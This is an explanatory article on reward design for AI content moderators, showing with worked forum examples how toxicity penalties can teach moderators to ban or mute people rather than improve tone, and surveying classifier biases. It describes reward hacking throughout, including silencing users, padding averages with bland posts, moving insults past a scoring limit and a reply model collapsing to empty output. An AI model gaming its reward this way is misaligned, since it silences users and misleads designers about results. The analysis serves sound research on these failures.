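# Designing rewards for AI content moderators, and how toxicity penalties can teach them to silence people

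## What a learned moderator is and what its reward does

Content moderation means governing what people post in an online community and how they treat one another there. *The Language of Approval* (2025) quotes the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who defines moderation's aims as to "facilitate cooperation and prevent abuse". Volunteers and paid staff have long done this work using written platform rules. Software now does much of it, and some of that software learns from data. A learned moderator is a moderation system whose choices come from training on labels or a reward rather than from written rules.

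A reward is a number that measures how well the system did. Existing classifiers rate how rude or abusive readers would find a message, usually from 0 to 1. Designers who want less abuse can subtract this rating, called the toxicity score, from the reward, so that training favors actions that lower it. The difficulty is that toxicity scores fall when people stop speaking as well as when they speak more civilly.

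### The moderator as a decision-maker

At each step the moderator receives an observation: the newest message, the thread around it, and usually something about the author, such as the age of the account or a record of earlier violations. It then takes an action. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, list the sanctions open to a social network, from no action at all up to permanent loss of the account. If one adds the things a moderator can say to people, the menu runs roughly from mild to severe:

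- do nothing;
- warn the author;
- reply in the thread, for instance with a question;
- suggest a rewording, before or after the message appears;
- demote the message, so that fewer people see it;
- remove the message;
- mute the author for a time;
- ban the author.

Some of these have their own research literatures. Systems like the one in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) suggest rewordings. A warning can also come before any harm is done. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people how likely their conversation is to turn hostile and whether the reply they are drafting would make things worse.

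The actions also work in different ways. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, point out that a removal alters the platform directly, whereas a warning acts on the user and may change what that user does next. So a warning, unlike a removal, lowers the toxicity on the page only if somebody responds to it.

### Learning from a reward, in one thread

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. An invented thread shows the steps.

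Ana complains on a town forum that a new cycle lane has taken the parking outside the pharmacy. Ben replies that only an idiot would drive to a pharmacy two tram stops away. A classifier gives Ben's message a toxicity score of 0.8. The moderator's observation consists of the two messages and Ben's record, which shows two years on the forum and one earlier warning. Its policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, assigns a probability to each available action, and the system samples one. Suppose it samples "suggest a rewording". Ben replaces his message with one that asks why anybody drives there when the tram stops outside (toxicity 0.2). Ana explains that her mother cannot manage the tram steps (0.1), and Ben proposes a loading bay (0.1).

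Let the reward at each step be minus the toxicity score of the message then on display, so that the moderator collects −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the action onward. Designers usually discount it, which means that later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return here is −0.2 − 0.09 − 0.081, or about −0.37. With γ = 0, only the first message after the action would influence training.

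Suppose that in another run the same policy draws "do nothing". Ben's insult stays up (0.8), Ana insults him back (0.7), Ben retaliates (0.6), and the return is about −1.92. In the last step, the update, the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly so that in similar situations it is more likely to suggest a rewording and less likely to do nothing. The same principle applies when the policy is a language model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the update as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of the others.

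Two update methods are common in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the return from each situation, raises the probability of actions that do better than predicted, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses no second model and instead compares each attempt's return with the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt. If four runs of Ben's thread gave −0.37 twice and −1.92 twice, the average would be about −1.14. GRPO subtracts that average from each return and divides by the standard deviation, so the two rewording runs score +1 and the two idle runs score −1.

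The example runs the same thread four times, which nobody can do with a live thread. Ben either received the suggestion or he didn't, and developers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. They therefore have to learn from large numbers of similar threads or build simulated users whom they can restart at will. This is why much of the evidence on learned moderators comes from simulation.

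### Three kinds of system

People use the word "moderator" for systems that do quite different jobs, and reinforcement learning has reached them to different degrees.

The first job is to label posts. A classifier takes a message and a platform rule and outputs whether the message violates the rule, often with a probability. Developers mostly build classifiers by prompting a language model or by training on human labels, though Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained one at Meta with GRPO. When the reward is agreement with an expert's label, the episode ends once the classifier outputs its label, so nothing people do afterwards affects the return. A classifier can still silence people, but only once somebody uses its labels to decide what to remove.

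A sanction-choosing agent uses such labels to decide what to do. On most platforms, hand-written rules still make this decision, such as disabling an account if its score passes a threshold. Wilson and colleagues replaced those rules at Meta with a system called PRO. It is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that predicts the consequences of single actions rather than planning a sequence. For each suspicious account, PRO predicts how much abuse and how much lost legitimate use would follow each available action. It then computes a weighted sum of the two and picks the action with the best total, with some randomness so that it keeps exploring.

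In a two-week experiment on Instagram, with about 546,000 accounts in each group, PRO cut the abuse measure by 59% compared with the rule-based system, and the number of days on which people used their accounts did not fall. On Facebook, where the existing rules were better, the cut was 4.5%. On one occasion, a bug in an identity check left some users unable to complete it. The recorded costs of that action rose, the system retrained on them, and within two days it had stopped choosing the check, without any engineer intervening.

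But the abuse in those experiments was scraping, the automated harvesting of user data, and involved no rudeness between users. To keep the computation manageable, PRO also leaves out the effect that an action against one account has on all the others. That simplification is tolerable for bots but would be a poor one for a forum, where the treatment of Ben may well decide whether Ana posts again.

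Other work on choosing sanctions has been done only in simulation. *PolicySim* (2026) uses a contextual bandit to learn interventions in a network of simulated users. Tessa and colleagues also simulate platforms, but their moderator uses a predictive model of the platform to search for good actions instead of learning a policy from rewards.

A conversational moderator, as Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, talks with a problematic user to guide the discussion somewhere more constructive. They took 20 heated threads from Reddit, asked paid participants to play the user who had written the offending comment, and had each of them exchange three turns with a bot. The best bots were GPT-4 following a developer's written instructions, with no further training on a reward. Participants found their feedback specific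 and fair, but the bots had much more trouble making people respectful or cooperative, which is what a moderator of tone is for. The evidence is thin because the participants were role-playing and each bot received only about 36 ratings.

Most conversational systems still work by prompting. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) used GPT-4 chatbots to talk with users who had posted toxic comments. The facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) checks a group chat every ten seconds, scores the possible interventions, and has GPT-5 write a message when the highest score passes a threshold. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), the prompt contains the same text the human mediators read. The instructions in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tell the model to speak rarely and to stay silent when unsure. That advice is sensible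 because *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) finds that language models step in too often. It also finds that small classifiers trained on existing discussions can better predict when a facilitator should intervene.

GUIDE is a partial exception. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested it on live groups of three in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*. Training leaves the language model frozen and changes only a written playbook. The team collected 432 real conversations, using about seven tenths for training and the rest for validation and testing. One model extracts lessons from the training transcripts and participants' feedback, another turns the lessons into rules, and a third evaluates whether the new rules lead to better interventions than the old ones. The final playbook has 53 rules. In 462 new conversations, participants rated friction and anger at 1.42 on a five-point scale, against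 1.60 under hand-written prompts, while the facilitator spoke about a quarter less often. The two ratings come from separate studies, not a randomised comparison. The groups were also paid volunteers discussing policy, dividing money or choosing a charity, which is very different from arguing in a hostile thread.

Reinforcement learning proper has been used in conversational systems mainly in simulation. Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing*, trained a facilitator for a counselling method that helps people persuade themselves to change a habit. The facilitator's observation includes the participants' recent moves and the stage of the session. Its policy picks the type of its next move, such as a reflection or a question, and a language model puts the move into words. Training made reflections,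 which the method recommends, more frequent with all four language models tested. The simulated participants' responses improved less consistently. With one model, the average number of statements they made in favour of change fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

*ProMediConv* (2026) trains a legal mediator's strategy in a similar way. Its reward comes from a language model that classifies the dispute at each turn as worse, unchanged, improved or resolved. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) offers a technique for training on whole conversations. It applies GRPO to multi-turn exchanges between an assistant and a simulated user, although it produces an assistant rather than a moderator.

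As of autumn 2026, there is no known published study in which a conversational moderator was trained with reinforcement learning and then used in real toxic threads. One may exist, particularly inside a company. There is almost no direct evidence of how such a moderator would treat people like Ben, so the case has to rest on related systems and on what is known about rewards in general.

### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

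Reward misspecification is a gap between what raises the reward and what the designer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward by exploiting that gap.

A cleaning robot that loses a point for every piece of litter its camera detects can get a perfect score by standing with its camera against the wall. Its owner wanted less litter, but the reward measured only visible litter, so training could produce this behavior without any malfunction or cunning. Dialogue systems have a similar problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with a model's mistakes, so an agent trained on them can learn to get approval without completing the task.

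The gap can be subtler. In GUIDE, the judge compared interventions one decision at a time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured restraint at each turn and left out how prolonged silence affects people's experience of the facilitator.

A moderator whose reward is built on toxicity scores can lower the scores without making conversation more civil. Suppose the moderator had muted Ben for a week instead of asking him to reword his message. The forum's toxicity would also have dropped, perhaps by just as much, and a chart of the scores might look the same in either case. When Ben reworded his message, he dropped the insult and kept his point about the tram. This is an example of tone improvement, a fall in toxicity among people who go on speaking and can still say what they meant. Muting him would have been suppression, a fall in measured toxicity that comes from fewer messages or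 fewer speakers.

Suppression is sometimes what a community needs, such as when an account posts nothing but threats. But if a reward doesn't distinguish silencing people from improving their tone, a moderator can get a perfect score by silencing everyone. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about abuse in general, noting that a platform that blocks all its users has no abuse left. So when a learned moderator is reported to lower toxicity, the question is whether people changed their tone or stopped posting. The toxicity score of the remaining messages can't answer this. For Ben's forum, the answer would take a record of who posted before the moderator arrived, who still posts now, and whether they can still make the points they came to make.

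## What a penalty on each toxic message teaches

Muting Ben for a week would have calmed his forum about as well as getting him to reword his message. A slightly larger example shows which of the two scores better under a simple penalty, and by how much.

Ten people post one message each per round, for ten rounds. Two are rude, and each message they write gets a toxicity score of 0.7. Each message from the other eight scores 0.1. The moderator acts once, before the first round, and can do nothing, warn the two rude users, ban them, or mute everyone. A warning cuts the two users' scores by 10%, to 0.63. Assume for now that the classifier scores every message correctly, that actions cost nothing, and that nobody else reacts to what the moderator does.

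The simplest reward is a per-message penalty, which subtracts the toxicity score of each visible message. If the moderator does nothing, the penalty each round is 2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.2, so the total reward over ten rounds is −22. Warning the two most toxic speakers raises the total to −20.6. Banning them leaves only the eight mild speakers and raises it to −8. Muting everyone raises it to 0, the highest possible total.

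Under this reward, even a more persuasive warning can't score higher than a ban. If the warning worked perfectly and the two users never wrote another rude word, their scores would fall to 0 and the forum would earn −8, the same as if the moderator had banned them. If the users remained even slightly rude, the forum would earn less than it would with a ban.

The update step makes matters worse. Suppose GRPO runs the forum four times and the policy picks each action once. The average return is −12.65, so muting everyone scores about +1.39, banning the two +0.51, warning −0.87 and doing nothing −1.03. The warning made the forum more civil and silenced nobody, but training lowers its probability because the two runs that silenced people earned more.

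The penalty gives the moderator a reason to remove anyone whose toxicity score is above zero, and classifiers rarely give a score of exactly zero. The moderator loses 1 point over ten rounds for each of the eight mild speakers it keeps, so the best policy removes them as well as the two users a human moderator might well ban eventually.

### Why the average is no safer

An obvious fix is to penalize the average toxicity score per visible message instead of the sum, so that a forum isn't penalized more just for being busy. The average is 0.22 if the moderator does nothing, 0.206 after a warning and 0.10 after the ban, so banning is still the best option by a wide margin. An empty forum has no average, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. Developers often have the code return 0 to keep training from crashing, which again gives an empty forum the best possible score.

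Closing this hole, say with a large penalty for an empty forum, doesn't remove the preference for exclusion. If n people post equally often and their average is m, removing a person who scores s changes the average to

m − (s − m)/(n − 1).

The average therefore falls whenever the person removed scored above it, and someone who wasn't above the old average may be above the new one. If five people score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.3. Removing the rudest lowers it to 0.25, which puts the person at 0.3 above average. After two more removals, the person at 0.2 is above average too, and removing them leaves one speaker. In the ten-person forum, the eight mild users all score the same, so the average is 0.10 whether eight of them remain or one does. The moderator neither gains nor loses by removing them.

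The average also has a loophole that the sum lacks. If the moderator can post and its own messages count, it can lower the average by posting bland messages. Ten of these a round, each scoring 0, would bring the average down from 0.22 to 0.11 while the two rude users carried on as before.

### Paying for each visible message

Neither reward penalizes a missing message. The natural correction is to add a bonus b for every visible message, so that a message with score s contributes b − s. The table compares the four actions under each reward. Higher is better in every column except the average score, where lower is better.

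| Action | Minus the sum of scores | Average score | Bonus of 0.3 | Bonus of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −22 | 0.22 | 8 | 43 |
| Warn the two | −20.6 | 0.206 | 9.4 | 44.4 |
| Ban the two | −8 | 0.10 | 16 | 44 |
| Mute everyone | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.3 is enough to make muting everyone the worst option, but the moderator still earns more by muting the two rude users, because each of their messages contributes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Keeping a person raises the moderator's reward only if the bonus b is greater than that person's score. The bonus is therefore an exclusion threshold, which the designer has set, perhaps without noticing, by picking a number that looked like a small encouragement to keep people talking.

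The same reasoning shows how good a warning has to be. Warning beats banning when the warned users' new score is below b. At b = 0.3 the warning would have to bring the two down from 0.7 to below 0.3, a cut of more than 57%, when the warning in the example manages 10%. With the weaker warning, the moderator prefers it to a ban only if

100b − 20.6 > 80b − 8,

that is, if b is above 0.63.

The threshold applies to the classifier's score, so a scoring error near the threshold can lead the moderator to ban or keep the wrong person. Suppose the classifier misreads one of the harmless speakers and rates each of her messages 0.4. At b = 0.3, every message she writes contributes −0.1, and over ten rounds the moderator gains a point by banning her. Someone who insults people in polite language and scores 0.2 contributes 0.1 per message.

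A high bonus can reward the moderator for letting quarrels continue. At b = 0.65, the moderator warns the two users, as it should, but it also now earns 0.05 for every message that scores 0.6. If a quarrel produces twenty extra messages at that level, the moderator gains a point by letting it run, and a moderator that can reply in the thread would have a reason to keep it going. With a bonus above 1, no message would be worth removing, not even a death threat with the maximum score. The bonus determines both how much rudeness the forum tolerates and how much the moderator is rewarded for messages regardless of their content, and there may be no value of b that gets both right.

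### Four other repairs and their loopholes

Some designers would keep the toxicity penalty and change something else, perhaps most commonly by adding a penalty for severe actions. Banning one of the rude users instead of warning him saves 6.3 points over ten rounds, so a penalty of more than 6.3 per ban makes the warning the better choice. But this penalty is fixed while the saving grows with time, so over twenty rounds the same ban saves 12.6 points. A penalty of 3 per person protects the mild speakers for thirty rounds, but over forty rounds the moderator loses 4 points for each of them, and muting them becomes the better choice again. A high penalty can make the moderator too lenient. If somebody joins, posts two threats scoring 1.0 each and leaves the account idle, the moderator loses only 2 points, so it leaves the account alone. The moderator will also favor whichever way of removing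 someone has the smallest penalty. If bans are heavily penalized and warnings are not penalized at all, it can warn a user repeatedly until he leaves.

A penalty for each action also creates a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) uses such a penalty to decide whose voice chat to monitor in *Call of Duty*. The system earns 1 − c for monitoring a player who turns out to be toxic, −c for monitoring one who doesn't, and 0 for not monitoring, so monitoring has a positive expected reward only when the probability of toxicity is greater than c. The voice software flagged toxic speech in 0.037% of the paper's roughly 207 million records, each covering one player in one match. A penalty of 0.01 would therefore restrict monitoring to players at least about 27 times as likely to be toxic as the average.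 The system is rewarded for detecting toxicity, not for reducing it, so it would earn nothing from a game in which everybody became polite. That does no damage while the system only listens, but it would be a bad reward for one that could also influence how people talk.

Shortening the horizon, the number of future rounds that count toward the return, does not by itself change the moderator's choice in the forum. Banning earns −0.8 in the first round and warning earns −2.06, so the moderator bans even if it looks only one round ahead. The horizon can matter when the reward also penalizes actions. With a penalty of 3 for each person banned, the moderator warns when it looks up to four rounds ahead and bans when it looks five or more ahead. A short horizon therefore discourages heavily penalized bans, but it also makes the moderator neglect slow effects. It would undervalue a warning whose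 effect builds up over weeks and ignore a banned user who comes back under a new name after the horizon ends.

Another fix is to count the toxicity of removed messages as well as visible ones. Deleting the two users' messages as they arrive would then still earn −22, so deletion no longer helps. But banning the users still earns −8, because people who can't post don't add toxic messages to the count. The moderator therefore has an incentive to ban people, or frighten them out of writing at all, instead of deleting their messages. It also has no incentive to take down a real threat, because the penalty is the same whether or not the threat stays up.

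A designer could also penalize the moderator for what a banned user would have written, for example by repeating the score of his last message every round. The ban then scores −22, which is worse than the warning. But nobody can observe what the banned user would have written, so the penalty rests on a guess that the moderator can exploit. It can wait until one of the two users posts something mild, say at 0.2, and ban him then, which makes the penalty 0.2 a round instead of 0.7. Using his average score over several months would make this harder.

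Finally, the designer can remove bans and mutes from the moderator's options. If it can only do nothing or warn, the moderator now chooses to warn under the plain penalty, because warning scores −20.6 and doing nothing scores −22. This may be the best of the four repairs for a forum with human moderators who can handle the serious cases. Without them, nobody can stop the user who posts only threats. Actions other than bans and mutes can also silence people. Demoting a message until no one sees it has the same effect as removing it, and a tool that rewrites Ben's complaint about the pharmacy as "I disagree" lowers the toxicity score by deleting what he had to say. A weekly cap on bans is a gentler limit, but it doesn't determine whom the moderator should ban.

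### When the other users react

So far the eight mild speakers have posted every round regardless of what happened to the other two. Real people may leave when they see others banned, or post less for fear of being next. Under the plain penalty, those departures raise the reward. If three of the eight quit as soon as the two are banned, the total is −5 instead of −8. With the bonus, departures lower the reward, but not always by enough to change the moderator's decision. At b = 0.3 each departure lowers it by 2 points, so the ban still yields 10 after three people have left, compared with 9.4 for a warning. Four people have to leave before a warning yields more than the ban.

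The available evidence on how bans affect everyone else comes from simulations. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), language models play the users who spread hateful posts. Removing the 10% of accounts that engaged most with toxic content shrank hateful cascades in dense networks by 7.5% to 12.9%, with 5.7% collateral damage to benign content. In a sparse network, the hateful cascade grew. If real networks behave like these simulated ones, the forum calculation, in which removing a fifth of the users cuts total toxicity by 64%, greatly overstates how much bans help.

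Some evidence points the other way. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) runs the same simulated network with and without bans to show what would have been posted without them. Bans removed content directly, by silencing the banned agents, and indirectly, through their effects on other agents. Much less of the lost toxic content came from the indirect effect than from the direct one, which suggests that the bans in that simulation mostly hit the agents producing the abuse. However, fixed rules determined whom to ban, and a policy trained on the penalty would have had an incentive to ban milder speakers too.

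A simulation can also make departures impossible. *Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025) models personalised interventions against aggressive users in a fixed network, though it acknowledges that people on real platforms come and go and block one another. It suggests adding reinforcement learning in future work. A moderator trained in a fixed network would never encounter a user who quits in disgust, regardless of how its reward counted participation.

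### Moderators trained on toxicity levels

Few systems test this kind of reward, because most reinforcement learning research on toxicity concerns detecting toxic messages rather than deciding what happens to the people who write them. For example, Singh (2020), in *Detecting Toxicity in a Diverse Online Conversation Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to recognise toxic comments. Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt (2026), in *PPO-CIS*, use PPO to choose which classifier to run on a message next, with penalties for wrong labels and delay. Their system processes 384 messages a second, compared with about 43 for a fixed sequence of classifiers, and is slightly more accurate.

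*Moderating Respectful Conversations Using Reinforcement Q-Learning and Markov Decision Process Approaches* (2023), a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, has a setup much closer to the forum. It models moderation as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The states are levels of toxicity in the conversation, and the actions are the moderator's possible responses.

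Q-learning, the training method, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state s and action a. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step the algorithm moves the entry toward what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets how far each update moves the entry.

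A simplified version of the forum, with invented rewards, has two states, "heated" and "calm". In the heated state the moderator can warn the two users or ban them. A warning earns −2.06 and leaves the forum heated; a ban earns −0.8 and makes it calm, after which every round earns −0.8. If the table starts with all zeros and α = 0.5, trying each action once gives −1.03 for warning and −0.4 for banning, so the table already favors the ban. With γ = 0.9 and no final round, the entries settle at −8 for banning and −9.26 for warning. The entry for warning is −2.06 plus 0.9 × −8, which is the value of warning now and banning in the next round.

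The thesis tests its agent on simulated conversations with different levels of toxicity and reports that it moderates accurately and adapts its responses. If the state records only how toxic the conversation is, the reward can't detect suppression. A calm conversation among ten people and a calm one among the last two are the same state, and in a Markov decision process the reward can depend only on the states and the action. The designer could give a ban a lower reward than a warning, but that is a penalty on the action, with the loopholes described above. To detect that people had left, the moderator would need the number of active speakers in its state and a reward that used it. The test has a similar limit, because accuracy at choosing responses to simulated messages doesn't show whether anybody would have stayed in the conversation.

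A more recent system does have a published reward table. Yashodha, Divakarla and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Real-Time Audio and Image Toxicity Moderation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two PPO agents for the chat platform Discord, one for voice clips and one for images. Each receives a set of classifier scores and related signals and picks one of four actions, for which it earns:

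| Content | Allow | Mute or blur | Warn | Kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Mildly toxic | −2.5 | +2.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Severely toxic | −2.5 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +2.5 |

This is better than the plain penalty in two ways. The agent loses points for acting against clean content, so it doesn't gain by silencing everyone. Its "mute" is also mild, and for voice it blanks out only the toxic words in a clip.

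But muting earns a higher reward than warning in all three rows of the table, so a warning is never the agent's best choice, however uncertain it is about a clip. The voice agent stopped using warnings. The image agent kept some, which Yashodha and colleagues interpret as caution in borderline cases. Their table gives blurring a higher reward in those cases too, though, so the warnings more likely reflect incomplete training. In the live system, hand-written rules restore the warning for a user's third and fourth violations and remove the user from the fifth onward.

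Of 1,000 test samples, the voice agent responded to 612 with a mute and 144 with a kick. A simple rule that muted everything toxic was slightly more accurate (98.4%, against the agent's 97.5%) but earned less reward per sample (1.58, against 1.77) because it never kicked anyone. So the learned agent looks better only if one accepts the reward table as the measure of success. The paper's headline figure of 91% of the maximum reward is also doubtful, because the totals it gives, 581 out of 600, come to 97%.

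The training data is the larger weakness. The agents learned from synthetic scores, three quarters of them toxic, a very different rate from that in the *Call of Duty* data. Each sample was independent, so an agent's action never affected what the person did next and could not cause anyone to stop speaking. The reward also gives no credit when people keep speaking.

The most suggestive evidence that a toxicity penalty can teach silence comes from a system that writes comments rather than moderating them. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 4 million Reddit comments to write replies. A toxicity filter gave −10 for a toxic reply, −5 for a moderately toxic one and 0 for anything else. An empty reply would presumably count as harmless, so the agent could avoid the penalty by writing nothing,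 much as the forum moderator could avoid it by silencing people.

One of Snell and colleagues' methods seems to have avoided the penalties by writing nothing. They don't say so, but it is the most likely explanation for their results. A setting called β controls how strongly the learned reward estimates override the language model's ordinary choice of words. At β = 1 the agent averaged −1.60. At β = 32 it had a perfect score of 0, but its entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, had fallen from 240 to 0.03. Two measures of similarity to real replies, one for shared words and one for meaning, had also fallen to zero. Other agents in the same experiments kept about 0.8 on the measure of meaning even when their replies shared almost no words with the real ones. Liu and colleagues had a milder, related problem, which they call length collapse, when they trained Meta's classifier. Their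 remedies included a reward for length and another for the quality of the reasoning.

Rewarding agents for upvotes instead produced a different failure. The agents that Snell and colleagues trained this way scored exactly −5 on the toxicity reward, which means the filter rated every comment moderately toxic. Their output varied so little that they may have been repeating one stock comment.

The paper's main method, which plans over several steps, performed better. At β = 4, human raters judged 4 of its 164 replies toxic, compared with 43 of 159 for a model that only imitated Reddit. At β = 32 they found no toxic replies, but they judged the comments at β = 4 more varied in 282 of 289 comparisons. The toxicity reward was −0.47 at β = 4 and 0 at β = 32, so a designer who looked only at the reward would have chosen β = 32 despite its less varied comments.

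## Choosing the measure: what toxicity scores capture and miss

The forum calculations mostly treated the toxicity scores as correct. Real scores come from a classifier that makes errors, and a moderator trained on them also learns from those errors.

### How a message gets its score

Developers build a toxicity classifier from comments that people have rated. For an early public dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, several crowd workers judged each of more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, later released a dataset called Civil Comments, for which it showed each comment to 3 to 10 people, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The share of raters who call a comment toxic becomes its label, so a comment that 7 out of 10 find toxic gets 0.7. Developers then train a language model to predict the label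 from the text, adjusting its parameters to shrink the gap between prediction and label. The trained model can score comments nobody has rated.

Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective API, is a free online service that scores any text sent to it. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score is predicted from the text and doesn't record whether anyone left, even though the definition seems well suited to a moderator that should keep people talking.

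*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that the link between toxicity and leaving is weak. The service defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make someone leave, but its instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The evidence that toxicity drives people away is also mixed. In one experiment the paper cites, removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media.

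People also disagree about what a score of 0.7 means. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted in a discussion on GitHub, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. On that reading, the score measures how many readers object, not how much harm the message does. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) accept that reading in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* and warn that a text scoring 0.7 isn't more severe than one scoring 0.5, only more certain to be toxic. A per-message penalty based on the score therefore subtracts more for a mild insult that everybody recognizes than for a veiled threat that only half the readers notice.

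Hartmann and colleagues question whether the scores are reliable even as probabilities. They report that Jigsaw normalized them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. If a score of 0.7 is exactly right for such a dataset, the odds that the comment is toxic are 7 to 3. In a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of (7/3) × (5/95), or a probability of about 11%. A designer who reads 0.7 as "probably toxic" there would be wrong about nine times in ten.

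A middling score can also mean either that half the readers would object to a comment, or that all of them would agree but the classifier can't predict whether they'd object. Real disagreement is common. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, is due to close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Developers whose rewards use Perspective will have to replace it, and once it closes they won't be able to rerun the old training to see what the replacement changed. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers can use these scores to compare a new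 classifier with Perspective, but the collection won't include scores for new messages.

Relying on the service caused problems well before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A platform that installed a moderator between two such versions could have reported a large drop in toxicity even if nobody had changed how they wrote.

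An update during training would do more damage, because a shift in the scores would change who crosses the exclusion threshold even though nobody had edited the reward. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention. A moderator that rewrites messages could lower its penalty by moving an insult past that limit.

The obvious replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reproduces Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the model behind its default name can change, as Perspective's did. Open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as abuse. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with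 clear versions, since a copy on one's own server doesn't change unexpectedly. But that copy becomes outdated as people invent new slurs. Their position paper doesn't test the replacements. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

### Whose messages get the wrong score

In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Words such as "gay" appear disproportionately often in the abusive part of the training data, so the classifier treats the words themselves as evidence of abuse.

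Dialect has a similar effect. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, who found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the error was in the labels. Annotators called a tweet offensive less often when they were told which dialect it was probably in. In later work by Sap's team, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Collecting more labels from the same kinds of annotators would therefore reproduce the problem.

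The bias persists in software people still use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open classifier from Unitary, which also makes Detoxify. On average, its toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. This is one benchmark by one independent researcher. But if the 1.8 ratio held on a forum where the moderator was penalized in proportion to each message's toxicity score, it would gain 1.8 times as much by removing a speaker of African American English as by removing a speaker of standard American English who posts as often.

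Other errors arise because people can use the same words for different purposes. If Ana writes "Ben called me an idiot and I'd like an apology", she repeats the insult to object to it. Friends who swear at each other in fun use the same words as people who are fighting, and Detoxify's documentation warns that the model scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries. All five flagged too many replies that opposed hate speech and too many slurs that members of a group had reclaimed for themselves. In the worst single result, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, though only half were hateful.

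Polite hostility produces the opposite error, a score that is too low. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments but 75% of those in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hate speech without slurs or open insults. Civil Comments came from Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, so the 21% probably understates how much Perspective misses elsewhere. False positives also varied widely. Perspective flagged 3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments and 42% in HateXplain, a set of short posts. The services may have changed since the researchers ran these queries in 2024, but a designer can't assume that an error rate measured on one forum will hold on another.

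Sarcasm often depends on what it responds to. "Great parking, well done" is a compliment under one photograph and an insult under another, but a classifier that receives only the sentence gives it the same score both times. Context can also lead people to judge comments more harshly. In the experiments reported in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, annotators judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had the context.

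### Why the errors grow under training

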